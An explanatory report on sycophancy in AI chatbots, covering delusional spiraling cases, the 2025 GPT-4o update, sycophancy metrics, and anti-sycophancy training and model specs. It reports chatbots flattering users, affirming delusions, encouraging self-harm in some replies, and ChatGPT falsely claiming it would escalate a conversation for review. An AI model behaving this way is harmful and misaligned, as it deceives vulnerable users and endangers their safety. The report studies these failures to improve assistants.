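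The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. This figure needs careful interpretation because one of the most common signs was a reflective summary of what the user had said. Therapists also use such summaries, which become collusive only if they present the user's belief as fact.

Chatbots' responses to users in danger are harder to excuse. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These percentages are rough because there were only 69 such messages, but even a few replies that encourage or facilitate self-harm could be fatal.

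Steven Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, over nearly a month, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. If an assistant falsely tells a frightened person that it has called for help, they may not call anyone themselves.

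Newer models do better in such conversations, but how much better is unclear. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had models write the next reply to 589 excerpts from the real transcripts. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots, though none was free of it. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did much better this time. The researchers had selected harmful conversations, so a new reply would often be less harmful even from the same model. The test also left out features such as memory between conversations. OpenAI and Google, whose models were tested, supported the study.

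### How common it is, and whether chatbots cause it

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Nicholls and colleagues. Among 900 million users, that would be about 630,000 people. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defines and detects such signs, and it doesn't show how many of these people were already ill or would have become ill without ChatGPT.

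Eric Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that a review of records at a large medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of these cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis. They may be especially vulnerable because, without an earlier episode, they are less likely to suspect that their thoughts are symptoms. But the percentage could also be high because they are younger and use chatbots more, or because doctors ask them more about what they were doing before they fell ill. The 61% also isn't the risk to a person in a first episode, which would depend on how many such patients used chatbots without getting worse.

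A chatbot might strengthen a delusion, but psychosis could also lead to heavy chatbot use, since someone who is already becoming psychotic may stop sleeping, avoid friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most attached users may have both talked longer and expressed more romantic interest. The transcripts can't establish what caused what because there was no comparison group of unharmed users.

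*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers causal evidence, but only about simulated people. The researchers varied how often a chatbot was sycophantic toward a user who updated beliefs rationally. More sycophancy made more users confident in a false belief, beyond the effect of a chatbot that merely made things up. This resembles the number puzzle, in which confirming examples made people surer of a wrong rule. The simulation shows one way chatbots could cause false conviction, but it doesn't measure how often they cause psychosis.

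Testing directly whether chatbots cause delusions would mean trying to give people delusions, which would be unethical. But the transcripts show chatbots adding claims and encouragement, so it is reasonable to think that they made some cases worse. Developers have enough reason to prevent that even if chatbots rarely cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Unusual beliefs that aren't delusions

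A psychiatrist can watch how a patient behaves, speak to relatives and read earlier records. Tahseen describes the clinician's task as testing the patient's account rather than disbelieving it. An assistant has only the user's text, and perhaps some memory of earlier chats. It can't diagnose a delusion, but it doesn't need to. If a user says that the neighbours are tapping on the wall and that they haven't slept for three nights, the lack of sleep is a reason to see a doctor whether or not the tapping is real.

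Some beliefs that sound like delusions are true. Some people harass their neighbours, and some abusive partners put tracking software on phones. In 1972, Martha Mitchell, the wife of Richard Nixon's former attorney general, told reporters about illegal activity in Nixon's circle, and many people dismissed her as mentally ill. The Watergate investigations later supported much of what she had said, and psychologists now use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for mistaking a true but unlikely story for a delusion.

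The assistant can look for a response that would be sensible whether or not the belief is true. If a user believes an ex-partner is reading their texts, the assistant could ask whether anyone else knows the user's password and explain how to see which devices are connected to their messaging account. This could reveal whether the ex-partner has access, and it does very little harm if nobody is reading the texts. But if the assistant keeps suggesting new checks each time one finds nothing, it would create the same cycle as reassurance in health anxiety.

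Religious and cultural beliefs call for similar care. Many people believe that God answers their prayers, so an assistant has no reason to treat a user's saying so as a symptom. If the user writes that God has told them to stop eating, the assistant should respond to the danger without trying to settle whether God speaks to people. It could ask whether a religious leader or relative they trust knows about this, since people from the same community are often better at recognising when a belief is unusual. Aquilina and colleagues found the most harmful replies in conversations about spiritual or messianic delusions, perhaps because models are less likely to question anything that sounds like faith.

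A user writing fiction can send exactly the same messages as a user with a delusion. In Nicholls and colleagues' tests, Grok sometimes noted in its reasoning that Lee seemed to be role-playing, but it continued the supposed story without asking him. It could have asked one short question: "Are we writing a story, or is this happening to you?" The user's answer won't always be reliable, but it is better than a guess. An assistant should ask again if the story starts to involve the user's own medication or family.

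An assistant can be more direct when the belief is about the assistant itself, because it has better information than the user about what it can do. If a user believes that the assistant is putting thoughts into their head, or has secretly contacted the authorities for them, it can say plainly that it has no way to do so. Many of these delusions concern the chatbot, so saying this may remove one of the user's reasons for believing them.

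### Why the answer may change as a conversation lengthens

A first message about living in a simulation could come from a philosophy student, so the assistant should discuss the arguments with curiosity and honesty rather than recommend a psychiatrist. If the same person writes 50 messages later that their family isn't real and that they have stopped taking their medication, the assistant has much more reason to suspect a delusion. It should then stop debating the idea and turn to the person's safety. A belief is more concerning if it grows firmer, makes the user lose sleep or relationships, or leads to a dangerous plan than if it is merely strange.

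The model's behavior also changes over the conversation. Language models adapt to the preceding text, including their own replies, so each reply that accepts a premise makes the next one more likely to build on it. Aquilina and colleagues call this "narrative debt", though they present it as a hypothesis. Nicholls and colleagues found that a long history can make a well-designed model more careful, but that isn't guaranteed. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 behaved worse with more context, although its predecessor GPT-5.2 had improved. The two tests used different conversations and measures, so developers need to check each new model on long conversations instead of assuming it will do as well as the last.

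If an assistant has already gone along with a delusion, a sudden change of tone can feel like betrayal. Claude Opus 4.5 often handled this well with Lee. It stopped the conversation, admitted that it had helped build the story, explained why it was worried and urged him to contact someone. But in a few replies, even this model still told him that the awakening was real while arguing against what he planned to do.

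If the assistant had spent two nights helping the user decode the tapping, it could write: "I've been helping you look for a pattern, and I shouldn't have. I had no evidence that the tapping was a message, and I think I've made this more frightening. Would you put the notes away for tonight and ring someone who can be with you? Who could you call?"

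## What do anti-sycophancy rules and training reward?

GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot replies in the harmful conversations that Moore and colleagues studied. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

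OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the update. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of the gap between those rules and how models behave. A written rule has little effect if training rewards something else.

### The GPT-4o update

During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

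Training can reward flattery without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings the rest, the frank reply scores higher, 0.67 to 0.53. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58.

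The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If people like being agreed with, a more agreeable model will do well on both.

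OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes mostly concern testing, and OpenAI didn't say it would stop training on users' ratings. It still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

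Researchers had described the underlying problem years earlier. In 2022, Perez and colleagues presented sycophancy as a bias that models acquire when developers train them on human approval, according to *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, found sycophancy in five AI assistants and examined the human judgments used in preference training. Judges were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. ChatGPT's users had much the same role as those judges in 2025.

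### How researchers measure sycophancy

Whether an assistant has deferred to a user depends on what it would have said to someone with a different opinion. One way to test this is to ask the same question twice, stating opposite opinions.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did this with six models. They took 500 prompts from each of three collections: quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole, pairs of answers to compare, and contested questions from debate websites. To each prompt they added a hint that the user leaned towards a particular answer, or away from it, and the model had to reply with a single word or letter. Their score is

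S = log₁₀ [(P(answer | user leans towards it) + τ) / (P(answer | user leans away from it) + τ)]

P is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer, and τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model says yes 60% of the time when the user leans towards yes and 30% of the time when the user leans towards no, S is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.3. A score of 0 means the user's opinion made no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to go against it.

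Most scores were positive, meaning that models gave an answer more often when the user leaned towards it. On the quarrels, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 1.3 times as often) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (about 3.3 times as often). Models deferred more when users sounded certain, and hints phrased as commands had the most consistent effect.

Mistral scored 5.97 when users firmly told it which of two answers to choose. With 500 prompts, a score can exceed about 2.7 only if the model never gives the answer in one of the two conditions, and above that, its size depends mainly on the choice of τ. Mistral's score therefore means that it always obeyed users who told it not to pick the answer and nearly always obeyed those who told it to, not that it was thousands of times more sycophantic than a model scoring 2.

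#### Pushing back after the answer

Another common test measures a model's flip rate. After the model answers a question correctly, the researcher writes something like "Are you sure?" and counts how often the model abandons its answer. Batzner and colleagues point out that this doesn't distinguish sycophancy from general unreliability. An inconsistent model will sometimes change its answer even when the user expresses no doubt, so researchers also need to measure how often that happens.

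A flip rate can also make a stubborn model look good. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When asked "Are you sure?", it abandons 20 of its correct answers, a flip rate of 25%, and corrects 10 of its mistakes, which leaves it with 70 correct. A model that never changed an answer would still have 80 correct and a flip rate of zero, but it would also ignore every user who had spotted a mistake.

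#### Questions without a correct answer

Neither test works well for the sister message. The message has no known correct answer for a model to abandon, and a researcher can't reverse only the user's opinion, because a user who thought their sister was busy probably wouldn't be hurt or planning to miss the wedding.

Measures of social sycophancy, such as those by Cheng and colleagues and by Klem and Peters, are meant for such cases. The most useful one for relationship advice is Klem and Peters' test, which gives a model both sides of the same quarrel. It can show that the model's verdict depends on who is asking, even if nobody knows who was right.

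#### How far should the user's word move the assistant?

An assistant that disregarded users' beliefs would be a poor listener. If a user who has known their sister for years is sure that she is ignoring them on purpose, that is some evidence that she is. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much this evidence should count.

Suppose that, without the user's opinion, an assistant would put the chance that the sister is ignoring them on purpose at 0.2. Suppose also that people in the user's position are three times as likely to say they are sure when it is true as when it is false. That ratio of 3 is the likelihood ratio. The calculation has three steps:

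- A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.
- Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.
- Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43.

The assistant should therefore become less doubtful but still think it slightly more likely that the sister isn't ignoring the user on purpose. Staying at 0.2 would dismiss someone who knows the sister much better than the assistant does. Any movement beyond that slight doubt is deference, and replying as though the chance were 0.8 would give the user's word a likelihood ratio of 16.

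The same calculation shows what goes wrong when an assistant gives way under pressure. If the user writes "I just know it" twice more and adds no new facts, the probability should stay at about 0.43. An assistant that counted each repetition as new evidence would raise it to 0.69 and then 0.87. But if the user adds that the sister has replied to their cousin, the assistant should take that new evidence into account.

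This approach treats moving too far and not moving far enough as the same kind of mistake, which a flip rate doesn't. Bhalla and Gligorić, by contrast, treat a user's certainty as social pressure unless it comes with new content, so their ideal score is zero. That is reasonable for debate questions, where a stranger's confidence is weak evidence, but less reasonable when users are talking about their own families.

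However, both numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers can set them in an experiment, but an assistant talking to a stranger has to guess. The assistant also replies in sentences, so two graders may disagree about what probability "that does sound worrying" implies.

#### The people missing from the measures

Batzner and colleagues object that only one of the sycophancy studies they reviewed used human raters, and those raters judged the model's overall performance, not whether it seemed sycophantic. Their review recommends calling the measured behavior "agreeableness bias" unless researchers also study how people perceive it.

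More recent experiments, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, have involved people. Studies like these are the only way to find out what sycophancy does to users. But developers can't rely on users to report sycophancy, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the affirming model was objective.

### Turning a measure into a reward

The simplest way to train against sycophancy is to include a sycophancy score in the reward. A grader, usually another model, scores each reply for helpfulness (H) and sycophancy (S), and the model learns to maximise H − λS, where λ sets how heavily sycophancy is penalised. If λ is too small, flattery still raises the reward, and if it is too large, the model learns to lower S whether or not that helps the user.

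What lowers S depends on the measure, and each has a flaw that a model could learn to exploit.

| Measure | What it counts against a model | A bad assistant that would still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite opinions | Changing its answer to suit the user's opinion | One that gives everyone the same wrong answer |
| Flip rate | Abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it | One that never accepts a correction |
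| Social sycophancy | Approving, comforting or accepting the user's framing too often | One that is cold and finds fault with everybody |
| Bayesian | Moving further than the user's word justifies | One whose starting estimate is badly wrong |

The social measures cause the most trouble for personal advice, because some of them count validation as sycophancy. A model trained to score lower on those measures could learn to leave out the kind of acknowledgement that made criticism easier to accept in Isley and colleagues' rewrites.

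#### Training for consistency

Consistency training does not need a sycophancy grader. The developer asks the model a question with no opinion attached and saves its answer, then adds an opinion to the question, such as "I'm fairly sure it's B", and trains the model to give the same answer. Nobody has to know the correct answer, so the method can use almost any question.

It also has two limitations. If the saved answer is wrong, the training teaches the model to defend a mistake. The method also requires that the added words contain no information that should change the answer. "I'm fairly sure it's B" usually meets that requirement in a quiz, but "I'm fairly sure she's angry, because she told my mother so" includes evidence, and training a model to ignore both would teach it to disregard relevant information from users.

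Bhalla and Gligorić tried a related idea without any training, using their debate questions. They showed each model ten worked examples in which it identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, reasoned from general knowledge, and then answered. For users who sounded certain, the examples cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 and Llama 4 Scout's to 0.06. They also report that models still responded to real evidence.

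Telling a model "Do not be sycophantic" was much less reliable than giving it worked examples, apparently because the instruction names the fault without giving the model a procedure to follow. The instruction helped some models a little and made others, including Llama, more sycophantic. It helped least when users sounded certain, which was when models deferred most.

### How Anthropic trained Claude on relationship advice

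Anthropic's study of personal guidance is the most detailed public account of a company measuring sycophancy in real conversations and then training against it. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

By these criteria, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because people ask about them more often, so they produced the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

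Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic suspects that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic is less likely to stay neutral when a user objects and the model has only one side of the story. But people may also push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already more likely to be sycophantic, which could explain some of the difference.

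The training then went as follows:

1. Anthropic identified the ways in which users pushed back before Claude gave in. Some criticised its first assessment, for example, and others supplied a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships.
3. Claude wrote two responses to each one.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well Claude followed its constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave.

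The grader in the last step used the constitution instead of the classifier's four criteria. Two of those criteria, pushing back and keeping a position, apply whether or not the position is right, so a model trained directly on them could score well by being obstinate. The constitution is harder to satisfy with a single habit because it covers much more, including honesty and respect for the user's autonomy. But the grader was a copy of Claude, so it may have the same blind spots as the model it graded.

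#### Did it work?

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The new model was given part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, then had to continue. This is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. It also improved in the other areas, although the new training conversations were all about relationships. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It disagreed with part of what the user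 feared and took the rest seriously, which is better than holding firm or giving in.

Anthropic warns that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. The choice of conversations could also exaggerate the improvement. If a test consists of cases in which older models failed, a new model will tend to look better partly because some of those failures were bad luck. The comparison also relies on automated grading, although Anthropic's staff checked a few results by hand.

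The classifier can't measure whether a user benefited, and Anthropic doesn't claim it can. The company describes reducing sycophancy as only one part of giving good guidance. It has also begun to monitor honesty and respect for autonomy in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long list of rules with short examples of good and bad replies. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, but a user can override a "user" rule by explicitly asking for something else.

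| Subject | What the assistant should do | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question, and give constructive criticism of ideas and work | User |
| Honesty | Tell no white lies, and don't withhold information that would materially change what the user understands | User |
| Ungrounded beliefs | Affirm the user's emotional experience, but not a belief that might lead to distress | Root |
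| Autonomy | Help users find their own way, without making big decisions for them | Root |

OpenAI's rule on agreement allows the assistant to empathise with the reasons for a user's view, as long as it doesn't change its own position merely to agree. OpenAI wants the assistant to be "a firm sounding board", not a sponge that gives out praise. In one example, a user asks about a short definition of the American electoral college and says the definition seems kind of bad. The good reply calls the definition accurate and suggests what a longer one could include. OpenAI marks "I think it's a great definition!" as sycophantic even though it contradicts the user, so unearned praise counts as sycophancy too. It also rejects a reply that agrees with the user and criticises the definition.

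The ban on white lies applies even when the truth is unwelcome. Suppose a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. Replying "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule because the assistant can't know that. A good reply acknowledges how the user may be feeling, says that the assistant can't predict what she will do, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. Under the same rule, an assistant shouldn't tell the user in the sister message that the sister is probably just busy.

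OpenAI's example of a relationship decision is a user who asks whether to break up with a man they are no longer sure they like. In the good reply, the assistant says that only the user can decide, then asks what felt different when their feelings began to change. In the bad reply, it tells them that asking the question means the relationship is over.

In OpenAI's examples on delusions, the right reply depends on how distressed the user is. If a user says calmly that newscasters can read their thoughts, the good reply asks whether there have been times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts. If the user is becoming stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI considers that reply inadequate. The assistant should then acknowledge the stress, say that it can't explain why newscasters would single them out, and suggest talking to a clinician or someone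 they trust.

OpenAI has revised the document since publishing these rules in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This addition is important for personal advice because "She has cut me out of her life" is an unsupported premise.

#### Can a user ask to be agreed with?

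A user can turn off the rule on agreement because it has only "user" authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, not with the mood of the conversation. Writing "Just be on my side tonight, I don't want advice" counts as asking, but merely sounding upset doesn't.

The distinction is sensible, but the first request is still ambiguous. The user may want comfort, which the assistant can give without endorsing anything, or may want to hear that the sister is cruel. An assistant can usually do what the user asks by validating the hurt without judging the sister's motives. The rule on ungrounded beliefs has root authority, so a user whose beliefs may be delusional can't override it by asking the assistant to confirm them.

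#### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a character more than it lists rules. Anthropic writes it mainly for Claude, uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, whereas OpenAI writes its rules mainly for people to read and debate.

An earlier text used to train Claude, known as Anthropic's "soul document", tells the model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It says that giving deliberately vague answers to placate people violates honesty. It also opposes sycophancy on the grounds of user wellbeing, and warns against encouraging people to rely on Claude when that isn't in their interest. Anthropic's account of its guidance study says that, under the constitution, good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy.

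Rules against vagueness address a failure that measures of sycophancy don't detect. An assistant could avoid both agreeing with users and correcting them by telling everyone that relationships are complicated and only they can decide. Its answers wouldn't change with the user's opinion, and it would never abandon a correct answer because it would never give one. But it would still fail a user if it could see that three days of silence doesn't show that their sister has cut them off, and kept quiet to avoid an argument.

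#### How closely models follow the rules

Both companies say that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI aims to write its rules up to about three months ahead of what its models do. It attributes the gap to training, which may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

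*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure the gap. The tests cover as many of the rules as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply more often. It thinks this mostly reflects real improvement, though a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few examples can show whether a model has understood a rule, but not whether it will still follow the rule after a user has objected for an hour, so OpenAI also tests sycophancy separately.

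### When the correction goes too far

Some models have gone past neutral and now contradict users. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.059 on the debate questions, close to neutral. Its average fell to −0.35 when users sounded certain, and to −0.97 when they phrased that certain opinion as a question. In that last case, Haiku was about nine times as likely to say yes to users who leaned towards no as to users who leaned towards yes.

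An assistant that moves away from the user's opinion depends on it as much as a flatterer does, because its answer still changes with what the user thinks. The worked examples that reduced sycophancy in other models made Haiku worse, taking its score as low as −0.374. Developers therefore need to know whether a model is sycophantic or already resistant before applying a remedy, since one that helps the first kind can harm the second. Haiku was sycophantic in the ordinary way on the quarrels, so a single model can make both mistakes on different subjects.

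Haiku had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether video games make children smarter, and its answers might have been more balanced if it could have explained them. Still, the result fits the evidence that fine-tuning models to resist users can also make them reject correct suggestions.

An average score can hide this fault. If a model agrees too much with half of its users and contradicts the other half, its average may be close to zero, and a developer could mistake it for a model that ignores irrelevant opinions. Haiku's average of −0.059 partly hides its much stronger reaction to confident users. Developers need to look at the spread of scores and test separately whether a model gives in to pressure and whether it accepts good evidence.

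### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Anthropic suspects that empathy makes Claude more likely to give in to pressure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the broader question of whether making an assistant warmer makes it less truthful in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They fine-tuned five models to write in a warmer style, then gave them tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. The warm models had error rates roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

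Models that the researchers trained to be cold didn't lose accuracy in the same way, so warmth itself, rather than training in a new style, seems to have caused the decline. One likely reason is that, in the human writing models learn from, people who are being kind often avoid correcting each other, so a model that learns to sound warm also learns to avoid correcting people.

That doesn't make the trade-off inevitable. In Chi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 gave more comfort when it played a friend or a therapist, but it agreed with users more only when it played the friend. Chi and colleagues changed the model's instructions, while Ibrahim and colleagues changed training, so the results aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that the kind of warmth a developer asks for matters a great deal. A model asked to "be warm and empathetic" is left to fill in the rest from examples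 of friends consoling each other. A developer could instead reward replies that acknowledge the hurt and still say that three days of silence doesn't settle anything.

Developers often adjust their assistants' tone. OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, and less than three weeks later made its responses "more measured and grounded in tone". Such changes look minor compared with a new model. So did the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI didn't announce in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Since training for warmth can raise a model's error rate, developers who change an assistant's manner should check again whether the assistant still corrects people who are wrong, including when they are upset.

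## Can the clinical techniques serve as a specification for an assistant?

Rules against sycophancy mostly list what a model should avoid, while the clinical techniques describe what to do instead. A developer might therefore want to write the techniques into a specification, a description of how a model should behave that is precise enough to train and test it against. Each rule would need a condition the assistant can observe, a response to give when the condition holds, and a test that independent judges apply the same way.

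An assistant could more easily follow the rule "If the user states another person's motive as fact, acknowledge the feeling, don't affirm the motive, and ask what else the user knows," because everything in it is visible in the text of the conversation. "Challenge beliefs that are holding the user back" doesn't work as a specification, because an assistant that has read one message can't observe what is holding the user back.

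### What each technique specifies

| Technique | Condition | Response | Goal it assumes | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive restructuring | A distressing interpretation that evidence could count for or against | Separate the event from the interpretation, weigh the evidence on both sides, and reword the belief | Less distress through more accurate thinking | Whether the user wants to examine the belief, and what to do if it is true |
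| Socratic questioning | The user knows something relevant but isn't considering it | Ask, listen, summarise in the user's words, then ask what they make of it | A conclusion the user reaches themselves | What to do when only the assistant knows the answer |
| Motivational interviewing | The user has mixed feelings about a change | Reflect both sides and draw out the user's own reasons | A change that somebody has already chosen | Which change to encourage, and whether the reasons rest on true beliefs |
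| Validation, as in dialectical behaviour therapy | A feeling or reaction that makes sense given its causes | Acknowledge the part that makes sense | Enough trust to work on change | When to challenge, and how firmly |
| Non-collusive empathy, from work with psychosis | A belief that may be a delusion | Acknowledge the distress, don't confirm the belief, and turn to safety and help | Safety and less distress | Whether the belief is in fact a delusion |

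The last column contains much of what an assistant has to decide. Cognitive restructuring comes closest to testing whether a belief is true, but it relies only on evidence the user knows and thinks to mention.

### Four messages

The techniques fit the sister message well. The assistant should validate the hurt. "She has cut me out of her life" is an interpretation, and the user has relevant information, so restructuring and Socratic questioning both apply. Motivational interviewing isn't needed yet because the user hasn't expressed mixed feelings about the wedding. The assistant might write, "Waiting three days to hear from your sister sounds painful. The silence doesn't show why she hasn't answered, though. How have things been between you lately?" A judge could check that this reply acknowledges the hurt, takes no position on the sister's motives and asks for something that could change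 the conclusion.

Suppose a user writes, "I've got a cold, so I'm finishing last winter's antibiotics to kill the virus." The user isn't distressed, and answering a Socratic question would take knowledge they don't have. A motivational interviewer could offer the information, but would first ask whether the user wanted it. The sensible reply is a correction: "Antibiotics don't work on viruses, so they won't help a cold, and they can have side effects. A pharmacist can suggest something for the symptoms." Therapists do explain facts to clients, which they call psychoeducation, but none of the techniques in the table covers when to correct a plain mistake, so the specification would need a separate rule for that.

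A third user writes, "It's wrong to put a parent in a care home, so I'm giving up my job to look after Mum." Evidence can't settle whether it is wrong. An assistant looking for distorted thoughts might call this all-or-nothing thinking, and so treat a moral conviction as a symptom. If the user were torn, the neutral form of motivational interviewing would fit. This user seems to have decided, so the assistant could ask whether their employer offers unpaid leave, which might let them keep the job without questioning their duty to their mother.

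The fourth message is cheerful: "I'm putting my £40,000 savings into a café. Everyone loves my cakes, so I'll make it back in a year. What do you think?" The assistant can work out that if each customer brought in £2 after all costs, the café would need 20,000 customers to earn back £40,000 in a year, or about 64 a day, six days a week. It could say that praise from friends doesn't show that so many strangers will come, advise against committing the savings yet, and ask what rent and sales the user has assumed.

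Socratic questions could draw the user's attention to the rent, but asking them instead of answering would be evasive. Therapists also developed most of these techniques for people who are unhappy or stuck, while the user with the café plan is too confident. OpenAI's rule that an assistant should give constructive criticism of ideas is a better guide here.

### Can judges agree on what a challenge is?

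*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently experts can label what a therapist is doing. The researchers, mostly from the health company Sword Health, sorted therapists' turns into ten "moves" by purpose. For example, "What evidence supports that idea?" is a question, but it counts as a challenge because it is meant to test a belief.

Five licensed psychologists learned the definitions, practised on two transcripts and then independently labelled 2,620 turns. Some came from recorded therapy and others from conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the therapist with a simulated client. On the recorded therapy, overall agreement averaged 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average hides large differences between moves:

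| Move | Agreement among psychologists | Agreement with an AI classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry (asking for information) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Shared understanding (reflecting and validating) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Interpretation (suggesting a hidden cause or pattern) | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Challenge | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Support for change | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The psychologists agreed least about some of the moves a specification would most depend on, including challenge, which covers much of cognitive restructuring, and support for change, which covers much of motivational interviewing. Both were rare in the transcripts, which tends to lower the agreement statistic, so the true difference may be smaller. But Chi and colleagues found a similar difference, with trained raters agreeing well on comfort and poorly on endorsement.

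Judges could differ over a question like "Could she be behind on all her messages?" It could be an inquiry, because an answer would give information, or a challenge, because it suggests another explanation, which the coding manual lists among the things a challenge can do. To choose, a judge has to decide the question's purpose.

A grader that trains a model has to make the same decision thousands of times. If it often mistakes inquiries for challenges, it will reward the wrong replies. The model may then learn to use stock phrases that any judge would recognise, such as "What's the evidence for that?", whether or not they help. Agreement was also lower, at 0.52 overall, on the sessions that Claude led without the list of moves, which are closer to what a developer's grader would have to score.

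The AI classifier, which ran on a DeepSeek model, matched the psychologists slightly better than they matched one another, and its results were nearly the same on every run. That makes it practical, but it could still repeat the same errors, and disputed turns may have no correct label. Adding more human judges would help with careless errors, but it wouldn't settle any differences over what counts as a challenge.

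Narrower questions might work better than the label "challenge". A judge could decide only whether a reply states the sister's motive as fact, or whether it asks for new information. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. They wrote each style of reply from a list of things to include and leave out, and two reviewers checked the replies. Readers then rated how Socratic the replies seemed on a seven-point scale. The two styles that contained Socratic questions scored 5.75 and 5.30, and the two that didn't scored 3.38 and 3.07. People can evidently recognise the technique in a carefully edited reply, though a grader would have to judge unedited replies from a model.

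Even if the psychologists had agreed on every label, the labels would describe only what each therapist did, not what the therapist should have done. Baldo and colleagues deliberately avoided asking what therapists should do, noting that expert clinicians disagree about that too.

### Giving a model the moves as tools

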